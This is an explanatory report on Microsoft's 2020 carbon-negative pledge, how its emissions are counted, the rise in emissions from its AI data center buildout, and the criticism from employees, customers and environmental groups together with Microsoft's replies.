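# Microsoft's climate pledges and the growth of its AI data centers

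## What Microsoft promised in 2020 and how its emissions are counted

Kanchwala reported in *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'* that current and former Microsoft employees have circulated an open letter accusing the company of putting artificial intelligence ahead of its workers, customers and climate commitments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, write in the company's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* that they are refining their strategies without lowering their ambition.

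Microsoft runs much of its software and cloud computing business from data centers, which are buildings full of servers that draw power day and night. AI models also run in data centers. Microsoft made its climate commitments in 2020, before the current AI boom, and much of the argument about them depends on the accounting terms they use.

### The pledge of January 2020

Microsoft (2020) made its main climate promises on January 16, 2020, in a post on its corporate blog. It promised to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning that it would remove more carbon dioxide from the air in a year than the company and its value chain (its suppliers, and the customers who use its products) emitted. It also promised to remove, by 2050, an amount equal to all the carbon it had emitted "either directly or by electrical consumption" since its founding in 1975. Unlike the 2030 promise, the 2050 promise leaves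 out suppliers and products, which by Microsoft's estimate accounted for about 12 million of the 16 million metric tons it expected to emit in 2020.

In Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), the set of tables that accompanies the sustainability report, the company breaks the 2030 goal into three parts:

- Cut Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, which come from its own fuel use and from the electricity and heat it buys, to near zero.
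- Cut Scope 3 emissions, which come from its suppliers and from the use of its products, by more than half from a 2020 baseline.
- Remove from the air whatever remains.

In 2020 Microsoft had set an earlier date for the near-zero target, "the middle of this decade", and planned to meet it largely by contracting for enough renewable power to cover all its electricity by 2025.

Microsoft's targets are set in tons and make no allowance for growth. In FY20, the fiscal year that ended on June 30, 2020, its Scope 3 emissions were 12.3 million tons under the rules it uses to track the pledge. To cut them by more than half, it must emit less than about 6.15 million tons in 2030, however many data centers it has built by then. If it emitted that much, it would also need to remove more than that amount in the same year. Microsoft expected to use more energy. It wrote in 2020 that economic growth would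 probably require more energy, and that the task was to use more while emitting less carbon.

Alongside the pledge, Microsoft set up a $1 billion Climate Innovation Fund, to be spent over four years on technologies for cutting and removing carbon. It also expanded an internal carbon fee, in place since 2012, under which each division pays real money for its emissions. The fee was $15 a ton for fuel, electricity and business travel, and from July 2020 it would also cover the rest of Scope 3, at a lower starting price.

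Other environmental pledges followed within months. In April 2020 Microsoft pledged to protect more land than it uses by 2025. In August Microsoft (2020) set a goal of zero waste by 2030 for its direct operations, products and packaging. In September it promised to become water positive by 2030, by replenishing more water than its operations consume. In July 2021 Microsoft's *Made to measure* (2021) added a stricter goal for electricity, which was to match the company's consumption with zero-carbon purchases in every hour and on the same grids by 2030. Microsoft (2021) also registered this target with the United Nations.

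### Neutral, net zero and negative

Microsoft had called itself carbon neutral since 2012. In the 2020 announcement it explained why it no longer thought much of the label.

A company that emits 100 tons of carbon dioxide in a year can call itself carbon neutral by paying a landowner not to cut down trees that hold 100 tons. The company's own 100 tons are still in the air, and the benefit depends on a guess about what the landowner would have done without the money. To reach net zero, the company has to pay to have 100 tons removed from the air, such as by new trees or a machine that filters the air. To be carbon negative, it has to remove more than 100 tons.

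Microsoft admitted that it had reached carbon neutrality mainly by paying others, such as landowners, to avoid emissions. It also admitted that, apart from employee travel, it had never calculated its Scope 3 emissions very thoroughly. Its claim of neutrality had therefore covered only a small part of its footprint. The 2020 pledge covers all three scopes.

A weakness of the term "carbon negative" is that it doesn't limit how much a company emits. A firm that emitted 20 million tons would qualify if it removed 21 million. The limit on Microsoft's emissions comes from its promise to cut Scope 3 emissions by more than half and the rest to near zero.

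### One data center, three scopes

The scopes come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most large companies use to report emissions. A single data center produces emissions in all three scopes.

Backup generators outside the building burn diesel when the grid fails and during tests. Microsoft owns or controls these generators, so their emissions count as Scope 1. Microsoft's Scope 1 emissions were 118,100 tons in FY20, less than 1% of its total.

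A data center's servers and cooling equipment run on power from the grid. Some of that power comes from coal or gas plants that belong to someone else. The emissions from generating the electricity the data center uses are called Scope 2. Microsoft includes both its owned and leased data centers in Scope 2.

Building and equipping a data center also causes emissions. Cement kilns and blast furnaces emit carbon dioxide in making the concrete and steel, and chip factories use a great deal of electricity to make the processors. These emissions, called embodied carbon, occur before the servers are switched on and count as Scope 3 for the data center's owner. Under the protocol, a company counts them in the year it buys the goods, so a building boom raises its reported emissions immediately, while the emissions from running the buildings are spread over the following years.

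Scope 3 also includes sources that have little to do with data centers, such as commuting, flights and the electricity that Xbox consoles use in people's homes. But Microsoft does not count the power that other manufacturers' computers use to run Windows. Its tables also have no line for emissions from what customers do with its services, although it said in the 2020 announcement that it would keep working with oil and gas companies.

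Much of Microsoft's Scope 3 figure is an estimate. For servers, the company models the emissions from manufacturing each design, based on its materials and components. For other purchases, it asks suppliers for their emissions per dollar of revenue and multiplies by what it spent with them. If a supplier gives no figures, Microsoft uses industry averages that the British government published in 2014, adjusted for inflation and exchange rates. As methods improve, it also recalculates earlier years, including the 2020 baseline. The accounting firm Deloitte & Touche reviewed the FY25 figures and reported that it knew of no material changes they needed. The review provided limited assurance, a lower standard than a full examination, and did not cover the earlier years.

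Microsoft publishes two emissions totals. One follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol throughout. Microsoft uses the other, its headline total, to track the pledge, and applies its own rules to three categories of Scope 3 in that total. For freight and business travel, it subtracts the benefit of certificates it buys for cleaner aviation and marine fuel. For its devices, it counts the power that all active Xbox and Surface machines used during the year, whereas the protocol total uses the estimated lifetime power use of the machines sold that year. The difference was small at the start. In FY20, the headline total was 12.88 million tons and the protocol total was 13.06 million.

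### Two ways to count electricity

Microsoft said in 2021 that its buildings plug into the local grid and draw from a pool of electricity that every power plant on the grid feeds. A company can choose whom it pays for electricity, but not which plants' electricity its data centers use. Companies therefore count Scope 2 emissions in two ways.

The location-based method multiplies the electricity a site uses by the average emissions per unit of electricity on the grid that supplies it. The market-based method counts emissions only from electricity that the company has not matched with purchases of renewable power.

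Suppose a small data center uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits an average of 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. (The numbers are invented, but 0.4 is close to Microsoft's real average in FY20.) Its location-based figure is 400 tons. If the owner then signs a contract for 1,000 megawatt-hours a year from a wind farm in the same market, the market-based figure drops to zero. The location-based figure stays at 400 tons because the site still draws the same amount of power from the same grid.

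| The site's year | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 1,000 MWh, no contracts | 400 tons | 400 tons |
| Uses 1,000 MWh, wind contract for 1,000 | 400 tons | 0 tons |
| Doubles to 2,000 MWh, wind contract for 2,000 | 800 tons | 0 tons |
| Doubles to 2,000 MWh, wind contract for 1,000 | 800 tons | 400 tons |

The third row matters most for a fast-growing company. The company can double a site's electricity use and still report zero emissions from that electricity if it also doubles its purchases.

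Both figures are correct. The location-based one shows how much a company relies on grids that still burn fossil fuel, but it gives the company almost no credit for funding a wind farm that wouldn't otherwise have been built. The market-based one gives that credit, but it gives the same credit for buying renewable power that would have been generated anyway.

Microsoft uses grid averages to estimate emissions from electricity that its contracts do not cover. If one buyer claims a wind farm's output and another uses a grid average that still includes the wind farm, the same clean power is counted twice. In Europe, Microsoft avoids this by using a "residual" average, which excludes power that buyers have already claimed. Elsewhere it generally uses the ordinary average, which probably slightly understates the emissions from its uncovered electricity.

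The choice of method has made a large difference to Microsoft's reported emissions from the start. In FY20, its emissions from electricity and heat were 4.33 million tons by the location-based method and 0.46 million by the market-based one. By FY25, they were 12.03 million and 2.71 million. The difference in method also seems to explain why the baseline Microsoft now reports, 12.88 million tons, is lower than the 16 million it publicly forecast for the year in January 2020. The forecast included about 4 million tons of Scope 2 emissions, which looks like a location-based number, while the baseline is market-based. Replacing the 4 million with the market-based 0.46 million lowers the forecast to about 12.5 million, a little under the baseline.

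Microsoft chose the market-based method for its 2030 goal. Its promise to bring Scope 2 emissions to near zero therefore depends on what it buys, and the company could keep that promise while its data centers still drew power from grids that burn gas and coal. Under this method, Scope 3 also made up more than 95% of the baseline, so the supply chain was always going to be the hard part of the pledge.

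### Certificates, contracts and carbon removal

The market-based method relies on certificates as proof of who bought which power. A wind or solar farm can receive one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates. These are called renewable energy certificates in the United States and guarantees of origin in Europe. Whoever retires a certificate, permanently taking it out of circulation, may claim that megawatt-hour of clean power.

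A certificate sold separately from the power is called unbundled. For example, a hydroelectric dam that has run for fifty years might sell its electricity to the town below and its certificates to a data center far away. The data center's market-based emissions would fall, even though the dam would produce no more power than before and coal plants would run just as much. The certificates bring the dam's owner some income, and enough demand for them could in principle encourage new plants, but a short-term purchase from an existing plant does little to help a developer build a new one. Microsoft used unbundled certificates for years to support its claim of carbon neutrality, and stopped buying them on short-term deals in February 2025.

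A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy the output of a particular plant, often signed before the plant is built. A developer who can show a bank that a creditworthy company will buy the power for, say, 20 years can borrow the money to build. The certificates come with the contract, so the buyer holds the same kind of certificates as a company that buys them unbundled. But the agreement can also get a plant built that would not otherwise have existed, in which case people in the field call the purchase "additional".

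*A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* (Nakagawa and Walsh, 2026) traces Microsoft's use of these agreements to 2013, when the company signed for 110 megawatts in Texas. Since its 2020 pledge, Microsoft has contracted for 40 gigawatts of new renewable capacity in 26 countries. By early 2026, 19 gigawatts were running, and the rest were due over the following five years.

Carbon removal, the last part of the 2030 goal, means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. In 2020 Microsoft listed the methods it might use:

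- Planting forests, or replanting lost ones.
- Farming in ways that leave more carbon in the soil.
- Burning plant matter for energy, capturing the carbon dioxide from the chimney and burying it. The plants took that carbon from the air as they grew, so the net effect is removal.
- Direct air capture, in which machines filter carbon dioxide out of ordinary air.

Forests and soils were available and comparatively cheap, so Microsoft planned to start with them and shift toward engineered methods by 2050 as those became viable. But a forest can release its carbon if it burns or is cut down, while carbon dioxide stored deep underground should stay there far longer.

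All of these methods are slow to start. Microsoft says in its 2026 sustainability report that an engineered project commonly takes three or four years to begin removing carbon after the developer decides to go ahead, and that trees usually need four to six years before they absorb much, even in good conditions. Contracted tons may therefore not be removed for years, and most projects need to be under way well before 2030 to help with a 2030 target.

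### Why the pledge looked strict in 2020

Microsoft and other big companies already had climate goals before January 2020. The press found the pledge Microsoft made that month unusual because of what it promised to remove and whose emissions it covered.

In *Microsoft wants to erase its carbon footprint*, a Reuters report, Nellis (2020) contrasted Microsoft with other companies, which had concentrated on cutting their ongoing emissions. Microsoft proposed to do that and also to remove carbon already in the air, including its own emissions from past decades. Its pledge to be carbon negative by 2030 was also new in covering its supply chain, a point O’Brien (2020) put in the headline of an Associated Press report, *Microsoft: ‘carbon-negative’ by 2030 even for supply chain*. A company can switch its own offices and data centers to renewable power by signing contracts, but it doesn't directly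 control a cement works or a chip factory, so a pledge that includes them depends on what other firms do.

Climate policy specialists paid most attention to the removal promise. In *Microsoft announces intention to go carbon negative by 2030* (2020), the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative (C2G) thought it mattered that one of the world's largest companies had accepted the need for large-scale carbon removal as well as urgent emissions cuts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had made that case in 2018, and C2G considered the international response slow. C2G also welcomed Microsoft's $1 billion pledge.

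These judgments of the pledge date from the week it was announced, before there were any results to assess. Microsoft was fairly frank about its chances of success. It called the goal a "moonshot", said it would not be easy to reach, and wrote that some of the technology it would need had not yet been invented.

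## The case that Microsoft put AI ahead of its climate commitments

### The workers' letter

The open letter was already circulating inside Microsoft before October 26, 2026, when the company offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees, according to Sakshi Post's *Microsoft Employees Revolt Against AI* (2026). It reached a much larger audience on November 6, when the New York Times reported on it while covering the buyouts. The offer went to staff in the United States, Canada, Britain and India, about 27% of the workforce according to Scripps News' *Microsoft offers a quarter of its global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026). Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, discussed the offer alongside the billions of dollars Microsoft is putting into AI data centers while it cuts jobs to save money.

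The writers sign as "concerned Microsoft workers" without giving their names. Kanchwala reports that the group is open to full-time staff, interns, contractors, vendors and employees of subsidiaries such as GitHub and LinkedIn. An outsider therefore can't tell how many of them work on data centers or energy, or how close any of them were to the decisions they criticize. People have good reason to stay anonymous at a company that is cutting staff, but this means their claims need support from evidence other people can check. Much of that evidence for the climate claims is in Microsoft's own tables.

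Much of the letter is about working conditions. The workers say that morale fell as Microsoft increased its AI spending, and they blame heavy workloads, repeated reorganizations and the threat of being replaced by AI. They say that managers push them to use AI tools in almost every part of their jobs, often with little training, and that they then lose time correcting bad output and rolling back features that don't work. They call this policy "speed-at-all-costs" (Kerr, 2026, *Joyless and demoralizing*). They want Microsoft to stop tying AI use to rewards and reprimands.

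According to Kanchwala, the workers' demands fall into three groups. They want Microsoft to adopt AI only if employees have a say in it and are protected, to protect the communities that AI affects, and not to sacrifice its environmental promises to AI. On the last point, they call on the company to renew its pledges to be carbon negative, water positive and zero waste by 2030. Microsoft made all three pledges in 2020 and has not withdrawn any of them, so the workers evidently doubt that it still intends to meet them.

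The workers also accuse Microsoft of giving up its climate target, or being ready to, in exchange for something it wanted more. That is a different charge from missing a target because a supplier failed or a technology came late.

### The argument behind the climate charge

Microsoft publicly promised to meet a quantified climate target by a set date. It expected its energy use to grow and made no exemption for that growth, so a critic can fairly say that the company had committed to meeting the target even if demand boomed.

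Microsoft's headline emissions total rose about 57%, from 12.88 million tons in FY20 to 20.29 million in FY25, although those years were supposed to lead to a steep fall.

The critics hold Microsoft's leaders responsible because they chose how many data centers to build and how quickly. In 2024, Brad Smith, the company's president, acknowledged the effect on its climate goal, which Microsoft had called a moonshot. He told Bloomberg that "the moon is five times as far away as it was in 2020", based on the company's own forecast of AI's growth and electricity needs (quoted in REDD-Monitor, *Microsoft won't save the planet*). In *What Microsoft's raw sustainability numbers tell us*, Endicott (2026) attributes a 25% jump in emissions in FY25 to new data centers and to Microsoft's decision to stop buying some clean-power certificates.

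The workers add that they had no say in any of this, even though employees had helped press for a climate pledge in the first place. In an earlier open letter, published in September 2019, Microsoft staff asked the company to commit to zero emissions by 2030, end its contracts with fossil fuel companies, and cut its contributions to lobbyists and politicians who deny climate change (Engadget, *Microsoft employees protest climate change 'complicity' in open letter*, 2019). Four months later, Microsoft announced that it would be carbon negative by 2030. An account published by Drilled, a climate reporting project, quotes Wilkinson, a member of Microsoft's employee sustainability group, who remembered concluding that the pressure had "worked". Employees who had campaigned for the pledge could reasonably expect Microsoft to consult them before putting it at risk.

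Microsoft's climate pledge and the rise in its emissions are both on record, and the rise is clearly linked to its data centers. It is harder to show that Microsoft sacrificed its climate goals for AI growth. It could in principle have built the same data centers and spent more on low-carbon steel, clean power and carbon removal. Critics need cases in which Microsoft's leaders faced a conflict between AI growth and a climate goal and chose growth. The rise in emissions alone doesn't prove this, and part of the FY25 jump came from giving up certificates that many environmentalists consider worthless.

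A defender might also say that if Microsoft had held back, Amazon or Google would have built the data centers instead and the atmosphere would be no better off. That could well be true, but Microsoft promised to cut its own emissions, and it would have kept that promise by building less even if its rivals had built more.

### What Microsoft's customers want

ClimateAction.Tech, a community of technology workers concerned about climate change, opened a separate letter for signatures on November 1, 2026. The letter, *Open Letter To Microsoft* (2026), is written on behalf of customers who run software on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and use other Microsoft products. The organizers plan to collect names until the end of December and send the letter in the first week of January 2027. They want a written reply within 60 days and a meeting with the executives responsible for sustainability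 and for large customers.

These customers have a practical reason to care. When a company rents computing from Azure, a share of the emissions from Microsoft's data centers counts toward that company's Scope 3 total, so if Microsoft's emissions rise, the customer's may rise too. If Microsoft publishes only averages and modeled estimates, the customer has to rely on them in reports to its regulators and investors. The signers say environmental data now affect which suppliers they choose.

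Their requests are far more detailed than the workers' climate demand. They include:

- A restatement of the 2030 targets as absolute reductions, with dated milestones along the way, and with cuts in emissions ahead of credits and removals.
- The energy, water and carbon cost of AI services per hour of computing and per million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Microsoft would report training a model and running it separately, region by region.
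- The energy and water use of every data center site, with evidence of how much growth in demand Microsoft absorbed through greater efficiency before it added capacity.
- The embodied carbon of new data centers and their hardware, with a plan for reducing it.
- Clean power matched to consumption in every hour and region, and disclosure of the hours in which it falls short.
- No new gas projects, including Project Kilby, a gas power project involving Microsoft and the oil company Chevron.

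They also want Microsoft to publish each site's exposure to heat, flooding and water shortage, and to stop presenting AI in general as a remedy for climate change. They say it should claim a climate benefit only for specific uses where it can measure one.

The requested AI metrics would give customers information they can't get from Microsoft's totals, which combine AI with email, file storage and everything else its data centers do. A customer who switches on an AI assistant for 10,000 employees, for example, can't work out how much that adds. A figure per million tokens would let the customer compare models or decide that a smaller one would do.

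In its first weeks the letter drew at least 33 signatures, from 18 organizations and 15 individuals. None of the organizations is a large, widely known company, and one is listed only as "Freelancer". The threat to buy elsewhere is therefore weak so far, though the organizers have until the end of the year to recruit larger, better-known signatories.

The letter's statistics also come from two different years. ClimateAction.Tech attributes all of them to Microsoft's 2025 sustainability report, which covers FY24 (Smith and Nakagawa, 2025, *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report*). Three of the figures are from FY24: the 168% growth in energy use since 2020, the fall of around 30% in Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and the Scope 3 share of roughly 97%. But the 57% rise in total emissions, which the letter dates to 2026, is from FY25.

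This mistake makes Microsoft look better. The company's Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions together came to about 0.58 million tons in FY20 by the market-based method. In FY25, Scope 2 alone was 2.71 million tons. So in the year the 57% comes from, these emissions were more than four and a half times the baseline, not 30% below it. Scope 3's share of the headline total could not have been more than 87%. The customers credit Microsoft with a reduction that its accounts no longer showed, and they direct attention to the supply chain when electricity had again become a sizable part of the total.

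### Stand.earth's campaign

The environmental group Stand.earth started its campaign several months before the workers' letter became public. It was responding to news that Microsoft was discussing whether to abandon its goal of matching its electricity use with zero-carbon power every hour. On May 12, 2026, more than 50 organizations published a joint letter urging Microsoft to keep the goal. Stand.earth's *Microsoft's faltering commitment to decarbonization goals prompts criticism in open letter* (2026) lists the Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA, Public Citizen and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice among the signers.

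NAVA's *Microsoft, Are You Abandoning Your Climate Goals?* includes a copy of the groups' letter to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates. Microsoft asks towns to accept data centers based on its promises about taxes, jobs and water. The groups ask why a town should believe those promises if the company can drop a climate promise when it becomes inconvenient.

Stand.earth also objects to Microsoft's recent deals for gas-fired power. It estimates that three projects with a combined capacity of 4.75 gigawatts could emit 15.52 million tons a year, about three quarters of Microsoft's headline emissions total for FY25. Emissions would reach that level only if the developers built all three projects and ran them for most of the year. The emissions Microsoft has reported so far include none from these projects.

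By September 2026, 52,257 people and 157 organizations had signed on at Stand.earth's campaign website, *Microsoft, Your Data Center Buildout Ran Into a Problem*. Stand.earth aimed that version partly at investors. It cited a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed additional data centers, and argued that local resistance made Microsoft's building plans a financial risk. In a later version, Stand.earth demanded that Microsoft accept a community's refusal of a data center as final and pay the full cost of any grid upgrades so that households don't have to. It also called for an end to fossil fuel projects and for round-the-clock renewable power backed by batteries. It ruled out gas plants with carbon capture, as well as biomass.

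Several of Stand.earth's demands go well beyond what Microsoft promised. The 2020 pledge doesn't mention a community's right to refuse, and it doesn't forbid gas. Microsoft could reject these demands without breaking the pledge, but it would break the pledge if it rejected the workers' demand that it keep its 2030 goals.

In its petition *Tell Microsoft to act like a climate leader*, Stand.earth asks Microsoft to apply the same standards to colocation data centers, where it rents space in a building that someone else runs, as to its own. Otherwise, Microsoft could meet a strict standard at its own sites while expanding in rented ones.

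### Emissions from the oil that AI helps to find

Holly Alpine, a former Microsoft employee, argues that what some of the company's customers do with its products causes more harm than the emissions from its own operations and suppliers.

Holly Alpine worked at Microsoft for a decade, pressed its leaders for years to cancel their oil and gas contracts, and resigned in 2024, according to *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse* (Roberts, 2026), an interview for the energy podcast Volts. In a September article for Fortune (2024), Alpine described leaving to build a coalition for better policy and standards. Holly Alpine and Will Alpine, another former Microsoft employee, founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign. They use "enabled emissions" to mean the extra carbon dioxide emitted because AI has made fossil fuels cheaper or easier to produce.

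Oil companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, which map underground rock with sound waves. Processing a three-dimensional survey used to take a year and now takes about two weeks, according to the Boston Consulting Group, as cited in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that AI could make another 470 billion barrels recoverable from existing fields. When oil costs less to find and pump, more wells are worth drilling, the price tends to fall, and people burn more of it.

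None of this appears in Microsoft's emissions accounts. If an oil company pumps an extra million barrels with the help of Microsoft's software, Microsoft reports the electricity its servers used. The oil company may report the emissions from burning the oil under its own Scope 3, but it has no reason to say how many of the barrels AI helped it produce.

The Alpines estimated the global effect with Nathan Geldner, an independent researcher, and Maksym Chepeliev, an economist at Purdue University. Their paper, *AI's fossil fuel applications enable more emissions than its renewables applications avoid*, appeared in the journal npj Climate Action in 2026. They took data and forecasts of how much AI improves productivity in fossil fuels and in renewable energy, and entered them into a computer model of the world economy. The model calculates how prices, output and energy use respond when an industry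 becomes more productive. They aligned it with the International Energy Agency's projections for 2035 and ran 64 scenarios, with AI adoption ranging from none to heavy.

When both industries adopted AI in parallel, global emissions rose by 0.47 billion to 1.8 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024. According to Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*, these enabled emissions are 3.3 to 13.3 times the International Energy Agency's estimate of current data center emissions.

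The result depends heavily on the size of the two industries. Suppose fossil fuels supply 80 units of the world's energy and renewables supply 20. If AI raises the output of each by 5%, the world gets four more units of fossil energy and one more of clean energy. AI would have to raise renewable output by 20%, four times as much, to match the fossil gain. These numbers are invented and leave out prices, which the real model includes, but the answer is close to the published result. According to Inside Climate News, AI would have to help renewables four to five times as much as it helps oil and gas just to keep emissions level. Holly Alpine concludes, in Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted*, that speeding up renewables can't produce a net benefit unless someone also restrains the fossil fuel gains.

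Alpine also told Axios for *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI did nothing for fossil fuels. This is consistent with the four-to-five-times figure if none of the 64 scenarios gave renewables an advantage that large. The finding therefore covers only the range of cases the researchers chose, and a bigger breakthrough in clean energy would fall outside it.

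The most serious technical objection is that the model does not estimate whether AI might speed up fusion power or cheap long-term energy storage. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised the researchers, told Axios that he didn't know how anyone would anticipate such advances and model them. He has a point, but leaving them out still biases the result, because a forecast can more easily include a modest improvement, such as a better way of reading seismic data, than a working fusion plant.

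Brian Janous, who used to work with Holly Alpine at Microsoft and now runs a data center developer, expects clean technology to win anyway and would rather focus on how AI can help it. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main US trade group, replied that its members are producing more energy while reducing emissions through better technology and practices. If it means emissions from wells and refineries, that doesn't answer the study's argument, which is mainly about the additional fuel that customers burn.

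A 2025 study from the Grantham Research Institute, published in the same journal, was much more hopeful. It found that AI could cut emissions by up to 5.4 billion tons a year over the next decade, Scientific American reported. That is three times the Alpines' upper figure. Both estimates could be right, because the Grantham study estimates what AI could save if people direct it toward cleaner transport, energy and food, while the Alpines model what happens when oil companies and renewable energy companies both use it to produce more.

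The Alpines' comparison with data centers also needs care because it sets a modeled effect, aligned with projections for 2035, against what data centers emit today. The ratio of 13 implies that data centers now emit about 0.14 gigatons a year. The number of data centers is growing quickly, so the ratio could be considerably smaller by the time the enabled emissions occur.

A separate modeling paper supports the general direction of the Alpines' result with a different method. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model that links economic growth to the climate. In the milder of its two economic scenarios, adding AI raises yearly emissions in 2100 from 61.8 to 76.2 gigatons. Both scenarios assume weak climate policy, with an average carbon price that starts at $6 a ton in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year. Governments could reduce the damage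 AI does through oil by setting a high enough carbon price, which would keep oil expensive to burn even if it became cheaper to extract.

Microsoft's share of the blame is uncertain. Roberts raised the objection with Alpine and Chepeliev that if Microsoft stopped serving oil companies, a competitor might sell them similar tools. Google said in 2020 that it would stop taking on such projects, and the oil industry's use of AI has accelerated since. Clara Vondrich of Public Citizen responds that technology companies do more than make general-purpose tools available; they sign contracts with oil companies and sell them proprietary tools designed to speed up production. That is a stronger case for responsibility than selling a word processor would be, but it doesn't establish how much oil would have stayed in the ground without Microsoft.

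The 1.8 gigatons is a high-end estimate for the use of AI across the world's fossil fuel industry, including tools from oilfield service companies such as SLB and Halliburton, so the full amount cannot be added to Microsoft's 20.29 million tons. Because Microsoft's 2020 pledge doesn't cover these emissions, the company could be carbon negative in 2030 by its own definition while still selling software that helps Chevron drill.

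## Microsoft's answer to the criticism

As of early December 2026, Microsoft was not known to have replied publicly to the climate part of the workers' letter. It had answered much the same criticism earlier in the year, most fully in July, when it published its FY25 sustainability report. Microsoft wrote these answers before the letter reached the press, so they don't address the workers' demands one by one.

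### What an executive told worried employees

In August 2026 Noelle Walsh, a senior Microsoft executive, wrote to staff about the company's data centers. Bloomberg, citing internal documents, reported that many employees had raised concerns about energy, water, carbon emissions and the effect on nearby towns. 新浪网's *微软试图安抚内部员工* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, gives the main points of Walsh's message.

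Walsh acknowledged that the rapid growth of AI had made it harder for Microsoft to keep its emissions promises. But Walsh wrote that data center hardware had recently become more energy- and water-efficient, and that the company had signed agreements that would add up to 40 gigawatts of renewable power around the world. Microsoft was also reusing or recycling more than 90% of the hardware it retired, and its data centers used water almost 90% more efficiently than its first generation had.

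Microsoft and its critics agree that AI is making the company's climate goals harder to reach, but they disagree about whether it has done enough in response.

Most of Walsh's evidence concerns efficiency, and a company can become more efficient while its emissions rise. If new servers do twice as much computing per unit of electricity but Microsoft runs four times as much computing, its electricity use doubles. Microsoft's energy use grew by 168% between FY20 and FY24, so efficiency gains had not come close to offsetting the company's growth. The water figure has little to do with carbon. Reusing hardware does help, because salvaged parts can replace new ones, whose manufacture emits carbon. But Microsoft can only salvage parts from machines it is retiring, and those come from the smaller fleet it ran several years ago.

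### The same goals in different words

*Responsibly building the AI future*, Smith and Nakagawa's (2026) foreword to the July report, gave the company's fullest defense. They write that AI is increasing demand for energy, water, land and materials, and that "sustainability solutions are not scaling fast enough to meet demand". They had expected growth to put pressure on emissions, and they see this pressure as a reason to work differently. After five years, Microsoft has better data on what works, so it is more willing to change its methods. They write that this "does not mean we are lowering our ambition".

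Microsoft has a good argument here. It stopped buying cheap certificates that did little to add clean power to the grid, even though this raised its reported emissions. A company that cared only about its figures would have kept buying them. Much of what Microsoft needs is also outside its control. In the July report, Microsoft points out that buying clean electricity isn't enough if the grid can't connect new plants or carry their power between regions. Its hardware suppliers in Asia depend on local grids that Microsoft doesn't run. It says it is pressing governments for more transmission lines, faster grid connections and easier access to carbon-free power.

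However, whether clean solutions are scaling "fast enough" depends on how quickly demand grows, and Microsoft controls a good part of that demand. Although it can't build a national grid, it can choose how many data centers to open before the grid is ready. It also knew in 2020 that it was relying on technology that didn't yet exist.

The claim that Microsoft expected the pressure is true in a general sense, since the company said in 2020 that it would probably need more energy. The claim is harder to reconcile with Brad Smith's remark in 2024 that the moon had moved five times as far away. Microsoft seems to have expected growth, but not on this scale.

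Microsoft's language has also changed. Its 2020 "moonshot" was a goal it might miss, but one with a numerical target and a deadline. In 2024 Smith kept the image but admitted that the task had become much harder. In 2025 Microsoft called its effort "a marathon, not a sprint". A marathon runner can recover from a slow start, but by then half the time to Microsoft's 2030 deadline had passed. In the 2026 foreword, Smith and Nakagawa use neither image. They write about being focused on outcomes "rather than attached to any single pathway" and never mention 2030.

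The date does appear on the page after the foreword, where Microsoft says it is still working to become carbon negative, water positive and zero waste by 2030. The workers later asked it to renew these three pledges. Microsoft gives the emissions cuts it must make in the fact sheet published with the report, not on that page. *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions* (Uko, 2026) reports that Melanie Nakagawa also maintained in July that the carbon target was still feasible. This is a weaker claim than saying that Microsoft is on track to meet it.

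A change of metaphor is poor evidence that a company has given up on a goal, but there is better evidence about Microsoft's separate target for hourly matching. Two months before the foreword, Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that the company might delay or drop that target, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Smith and Nakagawa don't mention hourly matching in the foreword. They say Microsoft will support "all forms of carbon-free electricity", in which they include fossil fuel plants that capture all their carbon dioxide.

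### The chart of avoided emissions

Smith and Nakagawa support their case with a chart that has two lines. The solid line shows the emissions Microsoft reported, which rose from 13 million tons in FY20 to 20 million in FY25. The dotted line is an estimate of what emissions would have been if the company had not taken four measures, and it ends at 34 million. The four measures are:

- Buying renewable energy.
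- Buying certificates for cleaner aviation and marine fuel.
- Making Xbox consoles more energy efficient.
- Cutting emissions in the supply chain for Surface devices.

The chart's figure of 34 million tons a year is an estimate. Microsoft has never reported emissions that high, although someone who saw the chart without its note might think it had. In the note, the company calls the estimate "directional in nature" and says that it is not part of Microsoft's emissions inventory, leaves out some of Microsoft's work on cutting carbon, and should not be added to the company's other claims about reductions or removals.

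Microsoft does not say in the note how much each measure contributed, but its data tables allow a rough estimate. Renewable energy purchases lower only the market-based Scope 2 figure, so their effect is the gap between the location-based figure of 12.03 million tons and the market-based figure of 2.71 million.

| Emissions in FY25 | Million tons |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's estimate without the four measures | 34 |
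| Headline total | 20.3 |
| Difference | About 14 |
| Gap between location-based and market-based Scope 2 | 9.3 |
| Remainder | 4 to 5 |

The choice of accounting method therefore explains about two-thirds of the difference. If Microsoft used the location-based figure, its headline total would be 29.6 million tons, with no change in actual emissions from power plants.

Electricity may also account for some of the remainder. Under Scope 3, companies report emissions from extracting and transporting power plants' fuel and from generating electricity that is lost before it reaches them. A renewable contract can lower those figures too. The fuel certificates, Xbox consoles and Surface devices may therefore have contributed less than 4 million tons combined.

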